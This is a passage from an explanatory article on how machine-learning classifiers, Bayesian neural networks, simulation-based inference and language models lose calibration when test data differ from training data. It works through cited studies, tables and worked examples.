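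A poor prior can also do more damage to a network than to an exact Bayesian. With enough data, an exact Bayesian will recover from a prior that gives the truth only a small probability. But if only ten of a network's 100,000 simulations used parameters near the true values, the network has trained on almost no data like the real data. Schmitt and colleagues therefore count a wrong prior as a source of error even if the simulator is correct for some parameter value.

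### Data outside the simulator's range

Cannon, Ward and Schmon (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference*, tested what happens when the simulator is wrong. Their simplest simulator draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean θ and a standard deviation of 1, then outputs only their average and standard deviation. The prior for θ is a wide bell curve centred on zero.

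They then added noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 100 numbers. At σ = 2, the standard deviation of the numbers rises to about 2.24. In the simulations it is nearly always between 0.8 and 1.2, so the network has no training examples near the new value.

This example is simple enough to calculate what an exact Bayesian would do. Under the simulator's assumptions, the standard deviation of the numbers carries no information about θ. The exact posterior therefore ignores it and is a bell curve around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. But the noise makes the average itself less reliable, so intervals based on this posterior are too narrow:

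| Noise σ | Standard deviation of the noisy numbers | Exact 90% intervals that contain θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 54% |
| 4 | 4.12 | 31% |

This loss of calibration comes entirely from the wrong model. Cannon and colleagues measured the networks' additional error by comparing their results with the exact posterior. They tested neural posterior estimation and two related methods, one that learns the likelihood P(x | θ) and one that learns a ratio of probabilities. All three were close to the exact posterior at σ = 0 but badly wrong at σ = 2, where the regions given by two of them did not overlap. Accuracy declined similarly every time the networks were retrained from a different random start, but the errors themselves were unpredictable, so nobody could have corrected for them.

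Cannon and colleagues repeated the test with 50 observations at each of five levels of misspecification, for this simulator and two others. One was a model of financial markets, in which they imitated a sudden shock by multiplying 16 of the 100 values by factors between 5 and 20. The networks generally became more overconfident and more erratic as the misspecification grew, and no method was satisfactory at every level on the market model. Averaging several networks helped in most settings but was not reliable. The paper reports most of its results as graphs without exact figures. The changes to the data were also artificial, and several only added noise, while real simulators are often wrong in more complicated ways.

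An older method, approximate Bayesian computation, did better on two of the three tasks. It runs the simulator many times and keeps the parameters whose output was closest to the observation. Cannon and colleagues kept the best 1% of 100,000 runs. On the bell-curve task, its regions were wide enough at every noise level, and on another task they were slightly too narrow only at the highest level. The method has no network that could extrapolate badly, because its answer consists only of parameters that were run through the simulator. On the market model, however, it was overconfident too.

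Ordinary sampling fails in an understandable way when the model is wrong. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains that, with enough data, it settles on the parameters whose simulated distribution is closest to the real one. A network has no such guarantee, so its answer may be far from those parameters.

### Can users notice the problem?

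A posterior from a bad extrapolation can look normal, so Schmitt and colleagues check the data itself. Their method uses one network to compress each dataset into a few summary numbers and another to turn those numbers into a posterior. They train the first network so that its summaries of simulated data approximately follow a standard bell curve. If the summaries of real data don't fit this curve, the method flags a mismatch. It needs no real data in advance.

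One test used a model of reaction times in psychological experiments. When the model was right, the network's results matched those of a trusted sampling program. When people's minds occasionally wandered and the model didn't account for it, the results differed considerably.

This check only detects differences that affect the summaries. Suppose the only summary in the bell-curve example were the average. The average of the noisy numbers would look ordinary, because the wide prior allows almost any value. The check would find no mismatch and the network would not have to extrapolate, but at σ = 2 its 90% intervals would still contain θ only about 54% of the time. Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, train networks to avoid summaries on which real and simulated data differ. They report more robust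 results, but the bell-curve example shows that removing a mismatch from the summaries doesn't necessarily restore calibration.

Another approach is to make the model more accurate. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) adds an explicit description of how real data differ from simulated data. In one of its benchmarks, this gave estimates near the truth with suitable uncertainty. A rival method, which tried to make the two kinds of data look alike, also gave estimates near the truth but was miscalibrated. *Addressing Misspecification in Simulation-based Inference through Data-driven Calibration* (Wehenkel, Gamella and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of real cases to correct the simulator's errors.

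### Why ReLU networks become more confident far from their data

Most networks have no explicit prior, but their architecture, initial weights and penalties such as weight decay make training more likely to produce some functions than others. This tendency is called an implicit prior. It matters most for inputs unlike any in the training data, for which the training labels do little to determine the output.

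Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such networks become almost certain of one class when the network's input moves far enough in almost any direction.

The proof starts from the shape of a ReLU, whose graph consists of two straight lines. A network built from ReLUs therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless the top two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between their logits grows without limit, and the softmax function turns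 that growing gap into a probability that approaches 100%.

Suppose the logit for "cat" rises by 0.3 per unit of distance in the last region, the logit for "dog" rises by 0.1, and both start from zero. After 10 units the gap is 2 and the probability of "cat" is 88%. After 50 units the gap is 10 and the probability is 99.995%, though the training data may contain no animals nearby. Temperature scaling with T = 2 would only double the distance needed to reach this confidence.

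Other architectures extrapolate differently. In a radial basis function network, every logit is close to zero far from the points its units respond to. Hein and colleagues used this to prove that the softmax probabilities there approach 1/K for each of K classes.

The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel values are bounded and so no photograph can be arbitrarily far from the training data. But networks are still often confident about images of pure noise. Hein and colleagues reduced this by filling half of each training batch with noise images and penalising confident predictions on them. Their strongest version searches near each noise image for the variation that gets the highest confidence and trains on that variation. This also lowered confidence on unrelated real images, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. In Bayesian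 terms, this training replaces part of the network's implicit prior with an explicit instruction about what to output where there are no labels.

### Is 50% the right answer far from the data?

Grefsrud and colleagues found in 2025 that the six methods they compared were all fairly well calibrated on most test data. They also tested the methods on inputs far from the training data. In their two main datasets, the classes differ only in how far their points tend to lie from the centre of a plane. About 94% of the points lie within 30 units of the centre in one dataset and within 20 in the other. The extra test inputs lay 80 to 120 units from the centre in one test and 700 to 1,000 in another.

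At these distances, the four methods based on ReLU networks generally gave one class a probability of almost 100%. Evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a measure of its uncertainty as well, was an exception on one dataset, where it gave noisy values around 90%. The Gaussian process stayed near 50%. The sixth method, a Dirichlet process mixture, models how the inputs are distributed. It gave about 50% after little training data but drifted towards 100% after more, which Grefsrud and colleagues suspect is a numerical fault.

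The formulas that generated the data also determine the true probabilities far from it, where the methods were meant to predict 50%. At 80 units from the centre, the less likely class has a true probability below one in 50 million in both datasets, so the Gaussian process would be wrong by almost 50 percentage points on any real cases there. Closer in, among the outermost test points of one dataset, the ReLU networks' outputs almost matched the true probabilities, while the Gaussian process's were too close to 50%.

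The networks' success there was partly luck. Grefsrud and colleagues also made a dataset in which both classes had the same distribution, so the true probability was 50% everywhere. Far from the training data, three of the network methods gave probabilities that varied greatly with the training settings and with the direction away from the data. Evidential deep learning gave 50% under some settings.

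Whether 50% is the right answer far from the data depends on the worlds the problem might have come from. Suppose class 1 is nearly certain there in half of those worlds, and class 2 is nearly certain in the other half. Someone who can't tell which kind of world they are in should answer 50%, which is calibrated over all the worlds even though it is off by about 50 points in each one. Always giving class 1 a probability of 100% would be right in half the worlds and completely wrong in the rest, for a worse average Brier score (0.50) than always answering 50% (0.25). But if the trend at the edge of the data continues in 90% of worlds, the calibrated answer is 90% for the class the trend points to.

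Splitting the probability equally is also not neutral, because the result depends on how the options are grouped. A classifier that did this with the options "cat", "dog" and "toad" would give "cat" one third. Merging "dog" and "toad" into "other" would raise that to one half, although nothing about the animals has changed. If 2% of the people in a screening programme have a disease, a scan too blurred to read should get an output near 2%, unless blurring is more common among the ill. An equal split would give 50%, which may still be useful as a warning to consult a doctor but is not a calibrated probability of disease.

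### Uncertainty from noise and from lack of data

A probability of 50% can mean that the outcome is random or that the forecaster has too little data. Statisticians call uncertainty from randomness aleatoric and uncertainty from lack of data epistemic. More training data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

Ben gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads both before he has seen any tosses and after 50 heads in 100, but his posterior for the coin's long-run rate of heads is much narrower after the 100 tosses. Under the uniform prior, a posterior with mean m after n tosses has variance m(1 − m)/(n + 3), so its standard deviation falls from 0.29 before any tosses to 0.05 after 100. Both forecasts are calibrated for a single toss if Ben's prior is right. But the chance that the next two tosses are both heads is one third before any data and about one quarter after 100 tosses. Someone who has to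 predict several related cases, or decide whether to collect more data, therefore needs to know the posterior's spread as well as the probability.

Grefsrud and colleagues calculated this spread for all six methods. For an ensemble, it is how much the separately trained networks disagree. It was usually close to zero for the ReLU networks far from the data, because they all predicted the same extreme probability. Even where evidential deep learning predicted 50% on the dataset with identical classes, its uncertainty estimate was near zero, so a user would have mistaken a lack of data for well-measured randomness. Replacing the ReLUs with units whose output is bounded helped only sometimes.

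A prior for a coin's rate of heads can also produce this kind of overconfidence. If the prior is equivalent to adding *a* imaginary heads and *a* imaginary tails to the real tosses, the forecast after *r* heads in *n* tosses is (*r* + *a*)/(*n* + 2*a*). Ben's prior corresponds to *a* = 1 and gives two thirds after a single toss that lands heads. As *a* approaches zero, that forecast approaches 100% and its standard deviation approaches zero. Grefsrud and colleagues note that the networks behaved as if they had a prior with *a* close to zero. They warn against taking the comparison literally, because the cause may be the shape of ReLUs or the approximations each method makes.

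### Why averaging over the posterior can make things worse

In the previous section, the student with a single best guess was overconfident, and averaging predictions over all possible weights corrected this. A Bayesian neural network applies the same idea to real data. It starts with a prior over the weights, usually an independent bell curve centered on zero for each weight, and averages the predictions of many sets of weights drawn from the posterior.

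Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that such averaging can fail badly when the inputs change. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that takes a lot of computation but approximates the posterior unusually well. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a Bayesian ResNet was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network trained in the usual way. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

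The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The pixels in the corners are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The failure then develops in steps:

1. The network multiplies each corner pixel by a weight. The product is always 0 in training, so the weight has no effect on any prediction.
2. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the training labels. Since the labels' probability doesn't depend on this weight, its posterior is the same as its prior, however many images there are.
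3. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior therefore contains a random value for the corner pixel.
4. If noise or fog brightens the corner at test time, the network multiplies the new value by this random weight and passes the result on to later layers.

A single network usually avoids this because weight decay pulls weights towards zero if they don't improve the predictions. The network then ignores the corner even when the corner is bright.

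In a linear model, the random weights cancel out in the average because they are as often positive as negative, but a ReLU can prevent this. Suppose the corner has a value of 3 and feeds a ReLU that outputs max(0, 3w), where w is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The ReLU outputs 0 when w is negative and a positive number when w is positive, so its average output is 3/√(2π), or about 1.2. In a single network with w = 0, it outputs 0. The average prediction therefore shifts in response to a pixel that has nothing to do with the digit.

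#### Beyond dead pixels

The same thing happens without any black pixels if the inputs have a fixed relationship in the training data. Suppose two neighbouring pixels x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Their contribution to a unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2.

The last term is zero in training, so the labels constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. The difference keeps the full spread of its prior, and it affects the output when noise makes the pixels unequal. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any linear relationship among the inputs. They also measured the weights of networks trained on MNIST and found that the spread in such directions almost exactly matched the prior.

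Noise does more harm than rotating or shifting a digit because it breaks the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which rotation and shifting largely preserve. The Bayesian networks performed fairly well on rotated and shifted digits. On foggy or brightened digits, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Each member of such an ensemble has its unused weights near zero, so averaging the members doesn't bring the problem back.

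The sampling takes so much compute that Izmailov and colleagues could run it only for fairly small networks and datasets. These results are about accuracy, but the mechanism also affects the probabilities, because random contributions to the early layers change the logits.

These results are consistent with the proof that a Bayesian with a matching prior is calibrated. The exact student stayed calibrated on a new input because its teacher's weight came from the assumed bell curve. Under the usual prior for MNIST, worlds where a bright corner changes a digit's identity are common, though in reality it never does. Averaging over the posterior carries this mistake into the predictions, while weight decay happens to remove it.

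Izmailov and colleagues therefore gave the first layer's weights a new prior, whose variance in each direction matches how much the training images vary in that direction, plus a small constant. Weights for dead pixels then stay close to zero. The new prior improved the Bayesian networks on most kinds of shift, and they often did as well as ensembles, but they were still less accurate than a single network on photographs with altered contrast.

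### Are the standard priors over weights reasonable?

In a 2020 essay, machine-learning researchers Carles Gelada and Jacob Buckman criticised the standard priors more generally. A large network can fit its training labels and still give almost any output on other inputs. If two functions fit the training labels equally well, Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the prior. So unless the prior gives more probability to functions that generalise well than to functions that fit the same labels but generalise badly, the posterior won't either. Gelada and Buckman saw no evidence that a bell-curve prior over weights does this, and concluded that there was little reason to trust the resulting uncertainty estimates.

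Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the study of dead pixels, defended Bayesian networks in several papers that year, including one with Izmailov. He argued that even when the prior over weights is vague, the architecture makes some functions far more probable than others. He and Izmailov pointed out that a Gaussian process can also fit randomly assigned labels, yet it gives them a much lower probability than the real ones. A model that can fit random labels can therefore still have a prior that strongly favors sensible functions.

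The CIFAR-10 results support Wilson on ordinary test images. If the posterior had given similar weight to functions that generalise well and functions that generalise badly, the Bayesian network could hardly have beaten the single network by 5 points. On the pixelated images, where the training data leave many directions unconstrained, Gelada and Buckman's worry was justified, and more exact inference didn't help.

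The improved prior of Izmailov and colleagues also rests on the assumption that a feature which never varies in training will not matter later. This is sensible for the corner pixels of digit images, but it would be wrong for the retina software if a kind of lesion absent from the hospital's patients turned out to be a sign of disease in the screening programme.

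## How much calibration do image and other classifiers lose when the data change?

The bound based on total variation distance allows anything from no loss of calibration to a complete loss, so researchers have to measure how much real classifiers lose. In most studies, they train a classifier on one dataset, measure its ECE on test cases from the same source, and then measure it again on altered or newly collected cases with known labels.

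### Damaged photographs

Ovadia and colleagues published the first large comparison of this kind in 2019. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested both on photographs that a program had damaged. The program applied 16 kinds of damage, such as blurring, at five strengths each, which gave 80 damaged versions of each test set.

They compared an ordinary network with several alternatives, including temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on undamaged validation images, and an ensemble of ten networks, each trained from a different random start. Another alternative was dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Dropout is usually used only during training, but here it stayed on at test time, and the final output for each image was the average of 128 predictions, each made with different units switched off.

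The table gives the median ECE over the damaged versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

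These figures pool all five strengths of damage. With every method, stronger damage worsened accuracy and calibration. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low under weak damage, but the ECE rose steeply as the damage got stronger. Ensembles had the highest accuracy on damaged images and the lowest ECE under strong damage.

On ImageNet, dropout made the probabilities better calibrated than the ordinary network's but less informative about individual photographs. Despite its low ECE, its median Brier score was 0.754, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.733. The ensemble's was 0.667.

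Ovadia and colleagues also found that doubling the filters per layer in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under moderate and strong damage, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more units. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but they take five times the computation and storage of one.

### Advertisements, news and bacteria

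In the same study, Ovadia and colleagues also trained a network on a dataset of 37 million online advertising records, about a quarter of them positive. Many of the inputs were categories, and they replaced some of these with random ones to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensemble did not have the large advantage in ECE that it had on photographs. Its ECE was 10.0%, no better than the ordinary network's, although its median Brier score was the best (0.366 against 0.385). Dropout had the lowest ECE, at 8.5%.

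For text, they trained a network on news articles from ten topics and then gave it articles from ten others. None of the network's classes was correct for the new articles, so ideally it would have spread its probability more evenly across the classes. Only the ensembles did this consistently, and temperature scaling made little difference.

They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and tested them on a mixture of those ten and 60 classes that were not in the training data. Even the best method, an ensemble, was correct in fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

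Stochastic variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method, did best on handwritten digits that Ovadia and colleagues had rotated or shifted sideways. But it was hard to get working on larger problems and did very poorly on the advertising data, so the results on digits were a bad guide to the other datasets. Izmailov and colleagues later found that Bayesian networks handle rotations and shifts fairly well but can fail badly on noise and fog.

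### Why averaging networks reduces overconfidence

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities of five networks that classify photographs as "cat" or "dog", each always with 95% confidence. On a clear photograph, all five choose "cat", so the average probability for "cat" is 95%. On a blurred one, three choose "cat" and two choose "dog", so the average for "cat" is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05)/5 = 0.59. The ensemble's confidence has fallen from 95% to 59%, even though each network is as confident as before.

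In general, if p_mk is the probability that network m gives to class k, and there are M networks,

max_k (1/M) Σ_m p_mk ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_mk.

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. The two are equal only if every member has the same top choice. Averaging therefore never raises confidence above the members' average, and it lowers confidence most where the members disagree. It can't help when all the members make the same confident mistake.

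Averaging the predictions of calibrated networks tends to make the ensemble underconfident on the source distribution. The ensemble's average confidence is at most its members' average accuracy, but the ensemble is usually more accurate than its members.

### New hospitals, scanners and places

A program that blurs photographs doesn't imitate a move to another hospital. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images that differed from the training images for real reasons. Four of the tasks were medical:

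| Task | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 35,126 from the United States | 5,406 from France and India |
| Finding disease on chest X-rays | 129,732 from one collection | 25,000 from another collection |
| Grading breast density on mammograms | 169,758 from one type of scanner | Images from five other scanners, and a different type of image from the first |
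| Classifying tissue slides | 272,192 from three hospitals | 119,958 from two other hospitals, with different staining |

The other four tasks used everyday images. The changes included unfamiliar varieties of the same animals and objects, photographs from new places, and drawings and paintings in place of photographs.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained some networks from random weights and fine-tuned others from foundation models, which are networks already trained on a very large collection of images. The fine-tuned networks were substantially better calibrated on both the original and the shifted images, whichever correction was applied afterward. Size did not explain the difference, because a network of the same size and design was worse calibrated when it started from random weights. Recalibration still improved the fine-tuned networks.

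The paper shows nearly all its calibration results as graphs, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size. It is also hard to tell which change worsened calibration, because the eye images came from equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to mobile phones, and both the patients and the prevalence of disease differed between countries. Correcting for the difference in prevalence might have removed part of the error, but a single ECE can't show how much.

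Roschewitz and colleagues also ran these tests on stored images, rather than measuring a network's calibration in clinical use before and after a change of site or period. In a clinic, staff may also change which patients they scan, or respond to the network's outputs in ways that affect later outcomes.

### Lowering confidence on purpose

A simple method worked well for single networks. Before fitting the temperature, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the validation images, about one for every ten images. The textures had nothing to do with the task, so they labeled each one with equal probability for every class.

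An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a two-class network gives 90% to its top class for every image, and it is right 90% of the time on the source. It is calibrated, so ordinary temperature scaling leaves it alone. Now add one texture for every ten images, and suppose the network gives 90% on the textures too. The output that minimises the cross-entropy over the mixture is

(10 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5)/11 = 0.864.

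The fitted temperature lowers every output from 90% to about 86%. At a new hospital where the network is right only 80% of the time, this reduces its overconfidence from 10 points to about 6. On the source data, where the network had been calibrated, it makes the network underconfident by about 4 points.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that, for networks trained from random weights, correction methods that used textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks. The textures helped with medical scans as well as with everyday photographs, which they resemble more closely. But on five of the eight tasks, better calibration on the shifted images tended to come with worse calibration on the original ones. The methods also use no information about the actual shift. The number of textures determines how far confidence falls, and the best number varied between datasets.

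Changing the training loss can lower confidence in a similar way. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly smaller number and divides the remainder among all the classes. If the share it divides is λ, the expected cross-entropy for K classes is lowest not at the true probability q but at

(1 − λ)q + λ/K.

With two classes and λ = 0.05, the value Roschewitz and colleagues used, label smoothing turns a true probability of 99% into an output of about 96.6%. They combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probability more evenly. Before any recalibration, the combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for networks trained from random weights. On two tasks it halved the ECE compared with ordinary training. After they recalibrated the trained networks, no loss consistently beat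 ordinary cross-entropy.

#### Temperature scaling before or after averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever correction they used. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted images than applying it afterward, but for most tasks scaling after averaging gave lower ECE on the original images.

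The inequality for ensembles suggests why. An ensemble of calibrated members tends to be underconfident on the source data, which offsets some of the overconfidence that a shift causes. Fitting a temperature after averaging removes the underconfidence, and therefore the offset.

Adding textures often made ensembles worse, including under shift on the eye, breast and tissue tasks, probably because averaging had already lowered the confidence enough. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend textures for single networks but ordinary temperature scaling for the members of an ensemble. An ensemble of fine-tuned foundation models, each with its own temperature, gave the best results overall.

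### Satellite images under cloud

Foundation models can still become very overconfident. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. For four collections of satellite and aerial images, they kept each encoder fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features, which is a common way to use such models.

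On clear images, the average ECE was 3.4% for the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 3.8% for those trained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths. The average accuracy of all 16 encoders fell as follows:

| Damage | None | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 84% | 15% | 8% |
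| Motion blur | 84% | 66% | 47% |

Confidence did not fall nearly as far as accuracy. At cloud strength 3, the ECE was 40.0% for the satellite and aerial encoders and 24.1% for those trained on everyday photographs. Temperature scaling had worked on clear images, but it did not help under cloud, where it changed these figures to 40.3% and 25.1%.

Calibration on clear images was also almost useless for choosing a model for cloudy ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE with and without cloud and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's τ was 0.07 between clear images and cloud strength 3, but 0.72 between cloud strengths 3 and 5, so some encoders do cope better with cloud than others.

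#### Ensembles, Gaussian processes and abstaining

Averaging five linear classifiers helped only in part. For one encoder, Prithvi, it lowered the ECE by 2.6 points at cloud strength 3 but raised it by 2.7 points at strength 5. All five classifiers received the encoder's same distorted features, so they probably disagreed less than five separate networks would have. Ovadia and colleagues had mixed results with a similar shortcut, applying dropout only just before the last layer. On damaged photographs, the median ECE with this method was worse than the ordinary network's for CIFAR-10, at 13.6%, but better for ImageNet, at 7.1%.

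Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but raised it on clear images from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

A common safety measure is to send the least confident predictions to a person. Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy rose when classifiers skipped the 10% of images they were least confident about. As the damage to the images got stronger, the gain shrank to zero, and for some encoders it became slightly negative. Confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, so no confidence threshold was useful for deciding when to ask a person.

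#### Why the satellite and aerial encoders did worse

Satellite and aerial encoders were more overconfident than the others under every type and strength of damage. Their features also changed less when the images were damaged. On a scale where 1 means the arrangement of the features stayed the same, they averaged about 0.82, compared with 0.61 for encoders trained on everyday photographs. If cloud barely changes the features, the linear classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much.

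This is only a correlation. The features of one encoder, Panopticon, changed little, yet it was among the least prone to confident mistakes. Encoders for everyday photographs are also often trained on blurred and recoloured images, which may have prepared them for this test. Because Lehmann and colleagues never fine-tuned an encoder, their results don't contradict those of Roschewitz and colleagues, who compared fine-tuned foundation models with networks trained from random weights.

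### Why a correction fitted on the source misses the shift

Temperature scaling fits one number, the temperature, using only source data, so it would have been the same whatever the target images were. The linear classifiers were already nearly calibrated on clear images, so their fitted temperatures were probably close to 1 and hardly changed the outputs on cloudy images.

In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) worked out an exact version of this argument for a simple graph network. A graph network classifies linked items, such as people in a social network, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours.

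Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the network's score t follows a bell curve with mean m in one class and −m in the other, both with variance s². By Bayes' rule, the odds of the first class are the ratio of the two curves at t:

exp(−(t − m)²/2s²) / exp(−(t + m)²/2s²) = exp(2mt/s²).

The network turns a score t into a probability with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). For a positive score, its confidence is σ(t), but it is right with probability σ(κt), where κ = 2m/s². A network calibrated on the source has κ = 1 there. On the target, it is overconfident if κ is below 1 and underconfident if κ is above 1. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 1/κ would correct either error exactly, but the source data contain no information about the target's κ.

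In Bahi's model, κ depends on the share of links that join items of the same class. Suppose this share is 80% in the source data, and the features separate the classes as strongly as the random noise blurs them. Bahi's formula then gives a κ of 0.59 if the share falls to 70%, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right 79% of the time. If the share rises to 90%, κ is 1.61, and the same predictions are right 97% of the time.

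Adding noise to the features, by contrast, always lowers κ in this model and makes the network overconfident, as the student was when its assumed noise level was lower than the actual noise in its teacher's scores.

#### When a source temperature helps by luck

Bahi also tested temperatures on five standard graph datasets after adding noise to the target features. The last column shows the best result possible with a single temperature chosen using target labels.

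| Dataset | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature fitted on source | Temperature fitted on labelled target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 14.5% | 20.6% | 2.2% |
| Amazon-ratings | 8.5% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Tolokers | 13.2% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Minesweeper | 12.3% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Questions | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The problem was fitting the temperature on the wrong data, not the method's simplicity, since a single temperature was enough on every dataset.

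Another of Bahi's tests suggests why the source temperature helped in some cases but worsened calibration on Roman-empire. At the lowest noise level, the classifier was underconfident on Roman-empire and overconfident on Minesweeper, by about 7 points each. A temperature fitted without noise would therefore raise confidence on Roman-empire and lower it on Minesweeper. Strong noise made the classifiers overconfident on both datasets, so the same temperatures would reduce the overconfidence on Minesweeper but add to it on Roman-empire.

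The same reasoning fits the 2019 results on photographs. If the ordinary ResNets were already overconfident on undamaged images, as Guo and colleagues' ResNets were, the temperature that corrected this would also have removed some of the extra overconfidence on damaged images.

Bahi's study is a single-author preprint. Its formula assumes a linear network, many links per item and a change that affects all items alike. The tests on the five datasets used logistic regression on features averaged over neighbours, so they don't show how deeper graph networks behave.

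#### Corrections that vary with the input

A correction can depend on the input even if it is fitted on source data. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) studies 3D object detectors, which self-driving cars use to find nearby vehicles and people and estimate their position and size. The paper points out that standard corrections apply the same adjustment to every input, whether it was recorded in heavy snow or clear weather.

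One calibration method for object detectors measures how closely a detected object's internal features resemble those of objects the detector found correctly in training. It can then raise the temperature for unfamiliar objects. The method also adjusts the stated uncertainty about position and size. Its developers report better calibration than with standard corrections for both a camera-based detector and one that uses laser scans, whether or not the data had shifted.

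Source data still don't determine how much accuracy falls when an input's features look unfamiliar. Two new scanners could make images look equally unfamiliar, though only one hides the signs of disease. When Roschewitz and colleagues combined an earlier familiarity-based correction with several standard corrections, calibration improved considerably on mammograms, got worse for some methods on tissue slides, and changed little on many of the other tasks.

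### Artificial damage and natural change

Researchers can add artificial damage step by step while keeping the photographs and labels the same, so any change in ECE must come from the damage. These experiments are good evidence that confidence often does not fall when the evidence in an image gets weaker.

But the base rates stay the same too, so these tests can't measure the effect of label shift. They also don't cover the kind of concept shift that raises default rates among similar borrowers. Very strong damage removes almost all information about an image's class, which few natural changes do. Under complete cloud cover, for example, even an ideal classifier could do little more than give the base rates.

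The strength of the damage is also arbitrary. Ovadia and colleagues' median weights all 80 damaged versions equally, but no real camera produces them in equal numbers. Lehmann and colleagues note that their strength 3 is not the same physical condition in every dataset. They also cite EarthShift, a benchmark with real changes of region, sensor and period, on which performance fell by roughly 15 to 20%. By contrast, Lehmann and colleagues' artificial cloud at strength 3 cut accuracy by more than half, so an ECE of 40% is not a forecast for a typical new region.

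Findings about which methods improve calibration on artificially damaged photographs hold only partly for natural shifts. Ensembles of networks improved calibration on both. Energy-based calibration, which sets a different temperature for each image, gave some of the best results on damaged photographs, but it also uses unrelated images that the standard methods in those comparisons did not have. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave ordinary temperature scaling the same unrelated images, which were textures, it did at least as well as energy-based calibration on natural shifts.

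## Are language models calibrated outside the data they were trained on?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The loss, cross-entropy, is a proper loss, so pretraining pushes the model towards calibration on text like its training text.

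People who use language models usually want the probability that an answer is true, whereas pretraining teaches a model to predict the next words of a text. The probability that a text continues with "Paris" is the same as the probability that the capital is Paris only if the text is accurate. Users' questions may also not resemble the training text.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions about popular misconceptions. One asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. English text usually follows the proverb and says you can't, but in fact you can. A perfect predictor of text could therefore give the false answer a high probability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that after pretraining alone, GPT-4 was only slightly better at TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5. It improved a lot after OpenAI trained it further on human feedback.

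There are also several ways to measure a model's confidence. The simplest is to use the probability of a token, which works well if the whole answer is one token, such as the letter B, but badly for free text. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" begin with different tokens, so the first token of each may have a low probability even if every likely reply names the same city.

Another measure of confidence is how often a model's replies agree. A researcher samples, say, 50 replies to the same question and groups them by meaning. If 35 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

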